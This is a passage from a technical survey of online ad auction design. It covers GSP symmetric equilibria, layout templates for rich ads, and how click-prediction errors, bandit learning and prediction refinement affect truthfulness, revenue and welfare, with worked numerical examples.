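GSP isn't truthful, so the effect of a score depends on the bids that advertisers settle on. Advertisers can revise their bids at any time and watch the results, so researchers usually assume that they reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no advertiser can gain by changing only its own bid. An auction often has many such equilibria.

Varian, and separately Edelman and colleagues, narrowed the Nash equilibria down to symmetric equilibria, also called locally envy-free equilibria. In a symmetric equilibrium, no advertiser would rather have another slot at the price set by the score just below that slot. This is stricter than a Nash equilibrium because an advertiser that moves up the page has to outbid the ad already there, and so pays more than that ad was paying.

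In the example with slots of 200 and 100 clicks an hour, three equally attractive ads are worth $10, $4 and $2 per click. The third advertiser gets no slot and bids $2. The second advertiser therefore pays $2 per click and earns $200 an hour. It would earn the same in the top slot at $3 per click, so it would prefer the top slot at any lower price. The first advertiser would prefer the second slot if the top one cost more than $6. The price of the top slot is the second advertiser's bid, so any bid from $3 to $6 gives a symmetric equilibrium. In the equilibrium with the lowest bid, the prices are $3 and $2, the same as in the truthful auction.

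Roberts and colleagues extend this result to every score of the form ab − d, where a and d can depend on the ad but not on its bid, and d is not negative. Let S be the score just below a slot. The ad's price in that slot is (S + d)/a, so its profit per click is

v − (S + d)/a = [(av − d) − S]/a.

The bracket is the gap between the score the ad would have at its true value and the score it must beat. The factor 1/a is the same in every slot, so it doesn't affect which slot the advertiser prefers. The auction therefore works like one in which all ads are equally attractive, each ad's value is av − d, and its bid is its score. Varian's analysis covers that case. Symmetric equilibria always exist, they all rank the ads as truthful bids would, and the lowest one has the same payments as the truthful auction.

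The formula covers ranking by bid, by wb, by the squashed score and by w(b − r), with or without a per-impression reserve. It doesn't cover a negative r, which a platform with uniform values would use if it put more weight on clicks than on revenue.

Lahaie and Pennock choose the lowest symmetric equilibrium because it gives a lower bound on revenue in any symmetric equilibrium. Roberts and colleagues have a better reason for choosing it, adapted from Benjamin Edelman and Michael Schwarz. In the model, advertisers know each other's values, although in reality they don't. It would be odd if the platform earned more in an equilibrium of this model than it could earn from advertisers that know only their own values. For a given ranking, the most it could earn from such advertisers equals the average revenue of the lowest symmetric equilibrium.

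There is some evidence that advertisers behave this way. Lahaie and Pennock examined two weeks of Yahoo! bids for a keyword with over a million searches a month, and needed only small adjustments to fit the bids to a symmetric equilibrium. Without assuming a symmetric equilibrium, the known guarantees are much weaker. Lucier, Paes Leme and Tardos (2012) prove in *On Revenue in the Generalized Second Price Auction* that GSP with a suitable reserve earns at least one sixth of the maximum revenue in equilibrium if all values come from the same regular distribution.

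### Scores that jump or curve

A per-click reserve that only filters ads is not linear in the sense of the theorem, because the score jumps from zero to rw when the bid reaches r. Roberts and colleagues give an example with r = 0.5 and slot effects of 1 and 0.5. Ad 1 has a value of 1 and an ad effect of 0.7, and ad 2 has a value of 0.6 and an ad effect of 1, so ad 1 should get the top slot.

In the second slot, ad 2 pays the reserve and earns 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.05 per page view. It would earn more in the top slot unless that slot cost it at least 0.55. If the score to beat is 0.55, ad 1 pays 0.55/0.7 = 0.786 per click and earns only 0.15, less than the 0.175 it would earn in the second slot. So no symmetric equilibrium has the ads in the right order. Including the reserve in the score solves this problem, because ad 1 then pays 0.571 per click for the top slot and earns 0.30.

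Virtual values generally curve, and Bachrach and colleagues leave open whether GSP behaves as well with a curved score. It can't always match the truthful auction exactly. Suppose a platform maximizes revenue and values between $0 and $4 follow the distribution

1 − F(v) = ((4 − v)/(4 + 16v))^(15/17).

The virtual value is 4(v² − 1)/15, so the platform ranks ads by w(b² − 1) with a reserve of $1. Slot effects are again 1 and 0.5. Ad 1 has a value of $3.50 and w = 0.1, and ad 2 has a value of $2.20 and w = 0.2. In the truthful auction, ad 1 gets the top slot and pays $1.97 per click, and ad 2 gets the second slot and pays $1 per click.

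GSP would charge ad 1 the same $1.97 if ad 2 bid $1.56. But at that bid, ad 2 would earn $0.127 per page view in the top slot and $0.120 in its own, so its advertiser would prefer the top slot. In the lowest symmetric equilibrium, ad 2 bids $1.60 and ad 1 pays $2.03.

The difference is only three percent here, but neither Bachrach and colleagues nor Roberts and colleagues prove that it is always small, or that a symmetric equilibrium always exists for a curved score. Lahaie and Pennock also say it is unclear whether any equilibrium would exist if the weights depended on the bids. Bachrach and colleagues suggest replacing φ with a straight line, which makes the theorem apply again but loses some revenue.

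### Layouts that compete for the same space

A results page might have room for either one large image ad or several text ads. Bachrach and colleagues call each complete arrangement of slots a template. They assume each advertiser wants only one class of ad, such as text or image.

The truthful auction needs no change. By their Theorem 6.1, the platform can still use the template with the highest total score and charge Myerson payments.

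The obvious way to extend GSP is to charge each advertiser the lowest bid that keeps its slot. That bid must now both beat the next ad of the same class and keep the template on the page. Suppose the platform maximizes welfare, all ad effects are 1, and the page can show either three text ads in almost equally good slots or one image ad. Four text advertisers have values of 100, 50, 25 and 10, and two image advertisers have values of 120 and 110.

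The text ads are worth 175 together, so the truthful auction shows them. The advertiser with a value of 100 pays 45, because the image ad would win if that advertiser bid any less. The other two pay 10 each, which is the value of the text ad left out.

GSP has a symmetric equilibrium in which the image advertisers bid their values and all the text advertisers bid zero. The image ad wins, and welfare is 120. A text advertiser acting alone would have to bid more than 120 to change the template, which is more than it would gain. The same bids are also a Nash equilibrium of the truthful auction, but there a text advertiser is never worse off bidding its value, so it has no reason to bid zero.

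Assuming that advertisers whose template loses bid their true values would not help, because the example would then have no symmetric equilibrium. The image ad could win only by outbidding 175, at a loss. If the text ads won, their bids would have to total at least 120. Their slots are almost identical, so their prices would also have to be almost identical to avoid envy, and the third advertiser can't pay more than 25. The second and third bids would then be at most about 25 each, so the first advertiser would have to bid at least 70 to keep the template. It would pay at least that much, which contradicts the requirement that prices be almost identical.

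Even without that assumption, a symmetric equilibrium may not exist if no advertiser bids above its value. In another example by Bachrach and colleagues, there are two classes of ads, each with advertisers whose values are 350, 300, 200 and 100. Either template gives one class three slots with effects close to 1. The other class gets three slots with effects close to zero, each far better than the next.

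In the nearly equal slots, the second advertiser can't bid much more than 200 without making the first one envious, so the three bids total at most about 750. In the steeply declining slots, advertisers have to bid close to their values to avoid envying the ad above, so the bids total at least about 800. Whichever template the platform chose, the class with the worse slots would have the higher total bids, and the platform would switch to the other template.

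When a symmetric equilibrium exists, its welfare can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible. The proof uses 2m advertisers with values near m/2 and m² advertisers with values near 1. One template has 2m good slots, and the other has room for all but one of the ads, in slots with effects of about 4/m. The best welfare is about m², but welfare is about 8m if the platform uses the larger template. In that case, everyone except perhaps the top bidder can win a slot by bidding about 1, and no advertiser can change the template alone.

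With m = 100, that is about 8 percent of the maximum, but the example needs more than 10,000 advertisers and slots. Bachrach and colleagues acknowledge that some of their constructions depend on large numbers, and ask whether these constructions represent real auctions. The text and image example needs only six advertisers, but it loses less than a third of the welfare.

They also tried ignoring the other templates when setting prices. The highest bidder in each class could then bid any amount to get its template chosen without affecting its price. Counting that bid as equal to the second-highest bid removes this incentive, but the other problems remain.

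### Restricted cases that work

GSP works as before for a class of ads that has the same slots in every template. It also works for one image ad against several text ads if the platform uses Gagan Goel and Mohammad Reza Khani's allocation rule. For each number j, the rule values each of the top j text ads at the value of the j-th. It shows the largest group whose total, counted this way, is at least the value of the image ad. If no group qualifies, it shows the image ad. Bachrach and colleagues prove that GSP payments then have a symmetric equilibrium with the truthful outcome of this rule.

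The rule gives up welfare to achieve this. In the example with values of 100, 50, 25 and 10, the totals 1 × 100, 2 × 50 and 3 × 25 are all below 120, so the rule shows the image ad, the same result as in the bad equilibrium.

Suppose blocks of ads can move around the page, and moving a block changes the effects of all its slots by the same factor. A symmetric equilibrium then exists if the platform chooses the template using only the second-highest bidder in each class. But this rule ignores the highest bidder's value, which could be any amount, so it can't guarantee any share of the platform's objective. If the platform instead chooses the template that maximizes its objective, a symmetric equilibrium may again not exist.

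### Truthful payments for rich ads

These results favour truthful payments when layouts vary, but finding the best layout can take too long. In *Simple Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization in Rich Advertising Auctions*, Aggarwal, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2022) study a page with a fixed amount of space. Each advertiser offers several versions of its ad, for example with and without images or extra links, and the platform can show at most one per advertiser. Choosing the best combination is NP-hard. The platform could use a good approximation instead, but combining one with VCG payments generally isn't truthful.

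Advertisers can also mislead the platform by withholding a version of their ad. Suppose the page has 4 units of space. Advertiser A offers a small version worth 2 that takes 1 unit and a large version worth 3.5 that takes 3 units. Advertiser B offers one ad worth 3 that takes 3 units. A standard method allocates space in order of extra value per extra unit, so it shows A's small version and B's ad. If A withholds the small version, the method shows A's large version instead.

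To prevent this, Aggarwal and colleagues require that neither a higher bid nor an additional version ever lowers an advertiser's expected clicks. They prove that Myerson payments then make it best to bid truthfully and offer every version. Their rule has three steps:

1. Go through all versions in order of value per unit of space and reserve space for each. A larger version replaces a smaller one from the same advertiser. Stop when the space runs out.
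2. Show each advertiser's most valuable version that fits in its reserved space.
3. Use this result with probability 2/3. Otherwise, show only the single most valuable ad.

In the example, steps 1 and 2 show A's large version whether or not A offers the small one. Welfare is 3.5 instead of the possible 5.

The lottery is needed because a tiny ad with a high value per unit of space can block a large and valuable one. The researchers prove that the maximum welfare is at most twice the welfare from the first two steps plus the value of the best single ad. A third of this bound is exactly the lottery's average welfare, so the lottery achieves at least a third of the maximum on average, and in some cases it does no better. No deterministic rule that meets their condition can guarantee more than half the maximum.

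If the platform uses GSP prices and a lottery with equal odds, every Nash equilibrium achieves at least one sixth of the maximum welfare, provided that no advertiser bids above its value. This is consistent with the arbitrarily bad equilibria of Bachrach and colleagues, which arise when the platform maximizes over an arbitrary menu of templates.

Aggarwal and colleagues tested practical versions of these rules on about 11,000 queries from a large search company, each with at least six advertisers. The versions keep going when an ad doesn't fit, and the rule that starts with the most valuable ad fills the remaining space too. The table gives averages relative to VCG, with Myerson payments for the greedy rules:

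| Rule | Welfare | Revenue | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy by value per unit of space | 95% | 66% | 11% |
| Greedy by value | 92% | 100% | 5% |
| Lottery over the two | 94% | 78% | 9% |
| VCG | 100% | 100% | 100% |

To compute a Myerson payment, the software finds an ad's GSP price, lowers the bid to just below it, runs the allocation again, and repeats until the ad gets no clicks. This takes many runs, but each is quick. The VCG running times come from a brute-force search, so a better algorithm could narrow the gap in running time.

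Of the three rules, the one with the highest welfare earns a third less than VCG. The researchers think this is probably because large losing ads have a low value per unit of space, so they do little to raise the prices small winners pay. None of the tested auctions had reserve prices, which could change the revenue comparison.

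## How prediction errors affect truthfulness

The payment rules described so far need click probabilities, which the platform can only predict. It uses these predictions both to rank the ads and to set prices. If advertisers pay per click, an error in the predicted ad effect changes who wins and at what price, but truthful bidding stays optimal. But a wrong estimate of how many clicks one slot gets compared with another can make lying profitable, even when every ad is in the right slot.

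### Wrong ad effects

Take a page with one slot. An ad's true click probability is w, the platform's estimate is ŵ, and the best rival has a score of S. If the platform ranks by b × ŵ, the ad's critical bid is S/ŵ, and winning gives the advertiser an expected utility of

w(v − S/ŵ).

The true click probability affects the size of this utility but not its sign. The advertiser gains from winning if v is above S/ŵ, and a bid of v wins in exactly those cases, so the advertiser can't do better than bidding v, however wrong ŵ is. The same is true of any score that rises with the bid, as long as the bid doesn't influence the estimate.

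With prediction errors, the auction stays truthful only if advertisers pay per click. Suppose the true click probability is 0.05, the estimate is 0.10 and the rival's score is $0.20. The critical bid is $2, so an advertiser that values a click at $3 gains $1 per click, or an average of $0.05 per showing. If the platform instead charged $0.20 per showing, the advertiser would pay more than the expected value of 0.05 × $3 = $0.15, so it would do better to halve its bid and lose the auction.

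With several slots, wrong ad effects are still harmless to truthfulness if the slot effects are right. By the staircase formula, slot k gives the advertiser a utility of

w Σ (v − cⱼ)(sⱼ − sⱼ₊₁), summed over j from k to K.

Each term is the profit from the extra clicks gained by moving one step up the page. An error in ŵ shifts the critical bids cⱼ, but an advertiser who bids v still wins exactly the steps where this profit is positive.

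The argument fails if advertisers supply the information used for the estimates. *Data-Driven Mechanism Design* (2024) studies advertisers that report private information about click rates to the platform. Per-click payments work if all ads share one click rate. If click rates differ between ads, an advertiser may gain by overstating its own rate and understating its rivals', because these reports affect its expected payment only by changing who wins.

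### Wrong ratios between slots

The price per click in slot k is an average of critical bids, weighted by the estimated slot effects. Overestimating every slot effect by the same percentage leaves the weights unchanged, but an error in the ratio between two slot effects changes them.

In an appendix, Wilkens and Sivan give an example with two slots, two equally attractive ads and no reserve price. The true click rates are 0.10 in the top slot and 0.09 in the second. Advertiser 1 values a click at $1.10, and advertiser 2 bids $1.00. The platform estimates the second rate correctly but estimates the first as 0.11. The higher bid still wins the top slot, which is the best allocation.

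Advertiser 1 should pay $1 for each click it gets beyond those it would have got in the second slot. There are 0.01 such clicks per page view, but the platform estimates 0.11 − 0.09 = 0.02. An error of 10 percent in one rate doubles the estimated difference between the slots. The price per click becomes $0.02/0.11 = $0.182 instead of $0.10.

| Estimate for the top slot | Price per click there | Advertiser 1's profit in the top slot | Its profit in the second slot |
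|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (correct) | $0.100 | $0.100 | $0.099 |
| 0.11 | $0.182 | $0.092 | $0.099 |

Profits are per page view. The second slot is free because nobody else is competing for it, and with the wrong estimate, advertiser 1 makes more profit there than in the first. In Wilkens and Sivan's example it bids zero, but any bid below $1 gives it the same profit.

The staircase formula shows which advertisers gain from lying. Let t be the true ratio sₖ₊₁/sₖ between neighbouring slots and e the platform's estimate of it. The price in slot k is then (1 − e)cₖ + e·pₖ₊₁. Comparing the advertiser's true profits in the two slots, it prefers the higher one only if its value is above

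cₖ + (cₖ − pₖ₊₁)(t − e)/(1 − t).

If e is right, the threshold is the critical bid cₖ. If e is too low, the threshold is above cₖ, and advertisers with values between the two gain by bidding less. In the example, the threshold is about $1.82, so advertiser 1 would want the second slot at any value from $1.00 to $1.82. If e is too high, some advertisers with values below cₖ gain by bidding more. If the platform had estimated the top rate as 0.095, the threshold would have been about $0.53, and an advertiser with a value of $0.80 would have bid more than $1.00 to take the top slot.

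The division by 1 − t makes the same error more harmful when two slots get nearly the same number of clicks. GSP prices don't depend on slot effects, so this error doesn't change them, but GSP isn't truthful even without the error.

The click-by-click form of VCG billing also doesn't require estimates of slot effects. In the example, advertiser 1 would pay $1 for each click on its own ad and receive a $1 credit for each click on the ad below. Its average payment would be $0.10 − $0.09 = $0.01 per page view, which is correct even if the platform is wrong about the slots. But when ads differ, the charge depends on the ratio of their estimated ad effects while the credit depends on actual clicks, so an error in that ratio makes the net payment wrong. The credit also gives an advertiser a reason to click on its rival's ad.

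An advertiser acts on its own beliefs about click rates, which the platform doesn't know. So even a platform with perfect estimates can face advertisers that think they would benefit from lying. Wilkens and Sivan cite anecdotal evidence, from a private communication, that advertisers adjust their bids according to how accurate they think the platform's estimates are.

### How much an advertiser can gain

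In a position auction with Myerson payments, an advertiser can gain at most 2Vε per page view by lying if values and bids are at most V and every click probability is within ε of its estimate. If the estimates were right, truthful bidding would be optimal. For any given bids, the ad gets the same slot and price as it would if the estimates were right, but its click probability can differ by up to ε. The profit on a click is between −V and V, so the advertiser's utility differs by at most Vε. The error can lower the utility of the truthful bid and raise that of the lie by this amount, so the limit is 2Vε. In the Wilkens–Sivan example, the limit is 2 × 1.10 × 0.01 = $0.022, and the actual gain is $0.007.

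*Truthful by Omission* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of argument for ads inside an AI assistant's answer. Its model assigns up to K ads to passages in each answer. A reader works down the answer and clicks at most one ad, so ads near the top reduce clicks on the ones below. To offset this, the platform leaves ads out at random, early ones more often. For example, if two ads would each be clicked by half the readers who see them, the platform shows the first with probability 1/2 and the second with probability 2/3, so each gets a click with probability 1/4.

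The platform computes these probabilities and the prices from its estimates. If every estimate is within ε of the true rate at which readers who reach an ad click it, an advertiser can gain at most

2VΔ per answer, where Δ = min{1, Kε}.

Δ is an upper bound on the probability that the first click goes to a different ad than it would under the estimated rates. Its formula includes K because an error about one ad also affects how many readers reach the ads below it, and it is capped at 1 because it bounds a probability.

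The bound assumes that values and permitted bids lie between 0 and V, and that whether a reader would click one ad is independent of whether they would click another. It also assumes that leaving out an ad doesn't change the click rates of the others among readers who reach them. The estimated model must match reality in the order of the passages and in which ads can be paired with which passages. Liu and colleagues suggest using the random omissions to partly test these assumptions, by checking whether an ad's click rate among readers who reach it changes when other ads are missing.

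The bound is not very informative for ads with low click rates. Suppose V is $10, K is 4, and readers who reach an ad click it with a probability of at most 0.05. A truthful advertiser never loses money in this auction, so lying can gain it at most 0.05 × $10 = $0.50. The bound is $0.80 when ε = 0.01, and it falls below $0.50 only when ε is below 0.05/8, or about 0.006.

In an example by Liu and colleagues, two ads have estimated click rates of 0.5 but true rates of 0.8. The first advertiser bids 1, and the second has a value of 1.5. If the second advertiser bids truthfully, both ads are selected and it earns 0.373. By bidding 3 instead, it removes the rival ad and earns 0.400, a gain of 0.027. The bound on this gain is at least 3.6, because V must be at least 3 to permit that bid.

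Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins (2008) object in *Characterizing Truthful Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms* that a small gain can still lead to a large lie when an auction is only approximately truthful. They add that an advertiser that expects others to lie may have more reason to lie itself. In the Wilkens–Sivan example, advertiser 1 gains less than a cent per page view by bidding zero, but the platform's revenue falls from 1.8 cents to nothing. Approximate truthfulness is enough only if advertisers don't bother to lie for small gains.

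### Payments based on observed clicks

The platform can also stop using estimates in its payments. The Myerson payment is b·A(b) − ∫₀ᵇ A(u) du. Charging the full bid for each click gives the first term on average, whatever the true click rates are. The integral depends on the clicks the ad would have received at lower bids. The platform can't observe those clicks by rerunning the auction on a computer, because it can show each user only one page.

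Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins (2010), in *Truthful Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation*, get around this by occasionally lowering bids for real. The method has three steps:

1. For each advertiser separately, keep the bid with probability 1 − μ. Otherwise multiply it by u^(1/(1−μ)), where u is a random number between 0 and 1.
2. Run the auction once with these bids and show the resulting page.
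3. Charge an advertiser its full original bid for each click if its bid stayed the same. If the platform lowered its bid, pay it 1/μ − 1 times its original bid for each click.

The lowered bids sample the click curve at random points, so the resulting clicks give the area under it on average. The payout must be large because the platform rarely makes it. Lowering bids also changes the click curve itself, and the exponent 1/(1−μ) corrects for that. The average payment then equals the Myerson payment for the auction with the lowered bids included.

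If μ is 0.01 in the Wilkens–Sivan example and advertiser 2's bid stays at $1, advertiser 1 pays $1.10 per click in 99 percent of auctions and receives $108.90 per click in the other 1 percent. About one page view in 1,100 leads to this payout. On average, advertiser 1 pays just under $0.01 per page view, so truthful bidding again earns it $0.100, compared with $0.099 in the second slot.

A truthful advertiser never pays more than its value, so the main risk falls on the platform, whose revenue from a single auction can be far below zero. Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins point out that this matters less to a platform that runs many independent auctions. Advertisers may also have to wait for a profit. In the example, an advertiser that gets 100 clicks has a 40 percent chance of receiving no payout, in which case it has paid its full value for every click and made no profit.

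A smaller μ keeps the outcome closer to the original auction but makes the payouts larger:

| μ | Share of the original auction's welfare guarantee that remains | Payout per click, as a multiple of the bid |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.7% | 9 |
| 0.01 | 99.5% | 99 |
| 0.001 | 99.95% | 999 |

Wilkens and Sivan prove that no method that runs the auction only once and works for every monotone allocation rule can improve on this trade-off when the probability of leaving all bids unchanged is above 1/e, or about 37 percent. At the same probability, no such method has a smaller worst-case payment or a smaller variance in payments, relative to bids. A method designed for one particular ranking could do better.

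The platform still has to put the slots in the right order. If it mistakes the second slot for the top one, a higher bid brings fewer clicks, and no payment rule can make the auction truthful.

Wilkens and Sivan also cover advertisers whose value per click depends on the slot. Their method drops each advertiser with probability γ (not the click weight here) and measures what the page is worth to the others. The platform pays each remaining advertiser that amount and charges each dropped advertiser (1 − γ)/γ times that amount. The average payment is the VCG payment for the auction with random dropping. Here the advertisers bear the large payments, and with γ = 0.01, a dropped advertiser may owe 99 times the value of its rivals' clicks. The method also assumes that the platform can find the assignment with the highest true welfare, which is hard with poor estimates.

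### Click rates learned during the auctions

A new ad has no record, so the platform can learn its click rate only by showing it. The usual model has one slot, k advertisers and T page views. Each advertiser bids once, at the start. On each page view, the platform shows one ad and sees whether the user clicks. It settles payments at the end. Regret is the expected welfare the platform loses compared with knowing the click rates and always showing the ad with the highest v × w. If we ignore advertisers' incentives, this is the multi-armed bandit problem, and the best algorithms keep regret to the order of √T for a fixed number of ads.

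Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins require truthful bidding to be optimal for every possible pattern of clicks, so that no advertiser regrets an honest bid. This requirement creates a problem with payments. Suppose ad A's advertiser bids $3, and the platform shows A to two users, who both click. If the bid had been below $2, the first user would have seen ad B instead, and the second would have seen A only if the first had ignored B.

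If the first user would have clicked on B, A would have received no clicks at the lower bid. Its critical bid is then $2 for each of the two clicks, so it should pay $4. If the first user would have ignored B, A would have received one click even with a bid near zero, so it should pay only $2. The first user never saw B, so the platform can't determine which payment is right.

The platform avoids the problem if it ignores bids whenever a user's response will affect which ads it shows later. Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins prove that, for two advertisers and under mild technical conditions, a truthful deterministic auction must work this way. The platform therefore has to use separate rounds for learning about ads and for earning revenue. It shows poor ads as often as good ones in the learning rounds, and it can't use responses from the earning rounds to choose later ads.

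A rough calculation explains the loss. Suppose the platform uses N of its T page views for learning. The average loss on each is roughly constant, so the total loss from learning is about N. The estimated click rates are then off by about 1/√N, so choosing the wrong ad can lose up to about T/√N over the remaining page views. The sum N + T/√N is smallest when N is of order T^(2/3), and regret is then of the same order. An ordinary bandit algorithm has lower regret because it shows a poor ad less often as evidence against it accumulates.

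With a million page views, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000, leaving out constants. The average loss per page view shrinks towards zero in both cases, but more slowly under the stricter form of truthfulness.

The exact lower bound is of order k^(1/3)T^(2/3). An auction that shows the ads in rotation for a fixed period and then chooses the best one matches this bound, up to logarithmic factors. For more than two advertisers, the proof also assumes that one advertiser's bid can't move a page view from a second advertiser to a third. Choosing at random among deterministic auctions of this kind doesn't beat the bound.

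Nikhil Devanur and Sham Kakade independently found a loss of order T^(2/3) for two advertisers. They measure the platform's lost revenue, while Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins measure lost welfare, as *Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms for Multi-Slot Sponsored Search Auctions* (2010) points out.

The bound describes the worst case, in which the best two ads are very close. *A Dominant Strategy Truthful, Deterministic Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanism with Logarithmic Regret* (Narahari, 2017) assumes the platform doesn't mind showing an ad within a chosen margin of the best, so it doesn't count those losses as regret. The remaining regret grows only with the logarithm of T, and the auction is still deterministic and truthful. Over T page views, however, the uncounted losses can add up to T times the margin.

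### Learning with random payments

Occasionally lowering bids also solves the payment problem in learning, because the platform can then compute payments using only the clicks it has seen. Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins apply their method to the whole run of T page views, which makes any monotone learning rule truthful on average over the platform's random draws. With μ = 1/T, the lowered bids add very little regret, so total regret stays on the order of √(kT log T), close to the best possible without requiring truthfulness.

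The learning rule must be monotone, meaning that a higher bid never reduces an ad's clicks. UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm that chooses the ad with the highest optimistic estimate of its value, meets this condition on average but can violate it for particular users. Suppose the first of two users would ignore both ads and the second would click on either. By bidding higher, an advertiser might win the first page view and lose the second, and so miss a click. An auction based on UCB1 is therefore truthful only on average over users' clicks.

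Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins designed another rule that is monotone for every pattern of clicks. Ads take turns in a fixed rotation, and the platform learns about an ad only from its own turns. It permanently drops an ad when the highest plausible value of its b × w is below the lowest plausible value for another ad. Other ads take over the dropped ad's turns. A higher bid can only keep an ad in the rotation longer and remove its rivals sooner. With the random payments, honest bidding is optimal on average over the platform's random draws, whatever users click, and regret is still of order √(kT log T). The rule itself uses no randomness, which confirms that the extra regret of deterministic auctions comes from missing information about clicks rather than the need for monotonicity.

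The payouts can be extreme. If T is one million and μ = 1/T, an advertiser that bids $1 and gets 10,000 clicks has a one-in-a-million chance of receiving about $10 billion. Raising μ to 1/√T reduces the payout to about $10 million, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of receiving it. The lowered bids then add regret of order √T at most, so total regret stays of nearly the same order. But $10 million is still more than most platforms would agree to pay an advertiser whose clicks are worth $10,000.

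A platform can avoid both the extra regret and the large payouts if it requires only that truthful bidding be optimal in the current auction, as the app store studied by Rashid and colleagues does. The current payment never depends on what users would have done in earlier auctions, so the store can learn with an ordinary bandit algorithm. However, advertisers that plan ahead may still gain by lying.

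## How prediction quality affects revenue, welfare and clicks

Per-click payments keep an auction truthful even when the predicted ad effects are wrong, but the errors can still put the wrong ads on the page and change what advertisers pay. Three properties of a predictor matter here. A predictor is calibrated if, when it predicts a click probability of p, users click a fraction p of the time. It orders ads correctly if its rank scores put them in the same order as the true scores. It is more refined than another predictor if it distinguishes more cases, for instance by using the user's location.

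A predictor can have one property and lack the others. Suppose ad A has a $2.50 bid and a true click probability of 0.02, while ad B has a $1 bid and a true click probability of 0.06. Showing A is worth $0.05 and showing B is worth $0.06, so a platform that ranks by b × w should put B first.

| Predictions for A and B | Calibrated | Scores | First ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 and 0.04 | yes | 0.10 and 0.04 | A |
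| 0.04 and 0.12 | no | 0.10 and 0.12 | B |
| 0.03 and 0.05 | no | 0.075 and 0.05 | A |

The first predictor doesn't distinguish between the ads and gives both their average click probability, which is calibrated if they appear equally often. The last predictor ranks the ads correctly by click probability but not by score. A bids 2.5 times as much as B, so B comes first only if its predicted click probability is more than 2.5 times A's.

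### Errors that all ads share

If every prediction is too high by the same factor, as in the second row, ranking by w·ψ(b) gives the same order. Prices also stay the same, because both sides of the equation that determines a critical bid grow by that factor and the per-click reserve doesn't depend on w. A platform that uses this score therefore only needs the ratios between ads' predictions to be right.

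That changes once the score has a term that w doesn't multiply. In the earlier example with the score wb + q, ad A bid $5 and had an ad effect of 0.10 and a quality term of 0.10. The quality term lowered A's price by $1 to $2.25 per click. If the platform mistakenly doubles all its predictions, that term lowers the price by only $0.50, and A pays $2.75. Doubling the predictions can also change the order of the ads. If A bids $3.80, it leads B by 0.48 to 0.45 under correct predictions but trails by 0.86 to 0.90 under doubled ones.

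A fixed per-impression reserve also depends on calibrated predictions. If an ad has a bid of $0.30 and an ad effect of 0.10, the platform values a showing at $0.03, which clears a reserve of $0.025. If all predictions are 20 percent too low, the platform values the showing at $0.024 and leaves the ad out. The minimum score that enforces a cap on the number of ads has the same problem because it is also a fixed amount.

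### Finer predictions

Sundararajan and Talgam-Cohen model a predictor as a division of all query–ad pairs into groups, with one click probability for each group. Refining the predictor means splitting groups so that each old prediction is the average of the new ones that replace it, which keeps the predictor calibrated.

In their example, someone in the San Francisco Bay Area searches for "pizza", and two pizzerias compete for one slot. One is in San Francisco and the other in San Jose. If the platform knows only that the user is somewhere in the area, both ads have a click probability of 0.75. If it knows the city, the nearer pizzeria has a click probability of 1 and the other 0.5. The table gives averages per search if values per click are uniform on [0, 1]:

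| Auction maximizes | Predictions | Revenue | Welfare | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare | 0.75 each | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| Welfare | 1 and 0.5 | 0.208 | 0.542 | 0.875 |
| Revenue | 0.75 each | 0.313 | 0.438 | 0.563 |
| Revenue | 1 and 0.5 | 0.323 | 0.458 | 0.594 |

In the welfare-maximizing auction, knowing the user's city lowers revenue by a sixth. The winner pays what showing the runner-up's ad would have been worth, and that is now less because the runner-up is usually a pizzeria in the wrong city.

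However, the goal that each auction maximizes goes up. Sundararajan and Talgam-Cohen prove that if an auction maximizes a weighted sum of revenue and welfare, refining its predictions never lowers that sum on average. The platform picks the ranking with the highest total score for each search, and with finer predictions it could still have picked the old ranking. The same argument covers a click weight, because w also multiplies the click term. The theorem assumes that the finer predictions are unbiased, but in practice very small groups may contain too little data for unbiased predictions.

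Any single part of the sum can still fall. Revenue did so in the example, and welfare can do so in an auction that puts weight on revenue. Sundararajan and Talgam-Cohen show that welfare never falls if two conditions hold:

- All values come from the same distribution, and (1 − F)/f never rises with the value. This is stricter than regularity, but uniform, normal and exponential distributions satisfy it.
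- For every pair of ads, the finer predictions either move the ratio of the two click probabilities further from 1 or reverse which ad has the higher one. Any refinement does this if the coarse predictor gave both ads the same probability.

The first condition means that the revenue correction is a smaller fraction of higher values. The score can then make only one kind of mistake, which is to rank an ad with a higher bid above an ad that is worth more because users click it more. Any such mistake with the finer predictions would also have happened with the coarser ones, which showed a smaller gap in click probabilities or the opposite order.

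Welfare can fall when finer predictions bring two ads' click probabilities closer together. Suppose a national pizza chain has a click probability of 0.8 everywhere. A small pizzeria in San Francisco averages 0.1, with 0.4 for users in the city and almost 0 for everyone else. Values per click are uniform between 3 and 5, and the platform maximizes revenue. With the coarse predictions, the chain always wins. This maximizes welfare, because showing the chain is worth at least 2.4, while showing the pizzeria is worth at most 2, even in the city.

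With the finer predictions, the small pizzeria wins about 14 percent of searches in San Francisco. Revenue from those users rises from 2.40 to 2.46 per search, while welfare falls from 3.20 to 3.09. Revenue rises because the small pizzeria is now a strong enough competitor to make the chain pay more, which it can do only if it sometimes wins.

The condition on values matters too. Sundararajan and Talgam-Cohen return to the original pizza example with values between 2 and 1,001, most of them small, for which the virtual value is 1 + (v − 1)²/1000. If the nearer pizzeria's value is 2 and the farther one's is 11, their virtual values are about 1.0 and 1.1. A platform that doesn't know the user's city shows the farther one, for a welfare of 5.5. If it knows the city, it shows the nearer one, and welfare falls to 2. Values average about 8, and knowing the city lowers welfare by an average of about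 0.15 per search.

### Predictions that are coarse on purpose

Finer predictions can weaken the runner-up, so a platform might earn more by predicting less precisely than it could. *Calibrated Click-Through Auctions* (Bergemann, Duetting and colleagues, 2021) studies this for one ad slot, with ads ranked by bid times predicted click probability. In its model, the platform knows the true click probabilities and all the advertisers' values, and it may use any predictions that are calibrated for each ad separately.

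Suppose two advertisers each value a click at $1. Each ad's click probability is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1, independently of the other's.

| Predictions | Revenue | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.625 | 0.875 |
| Always 0.75 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
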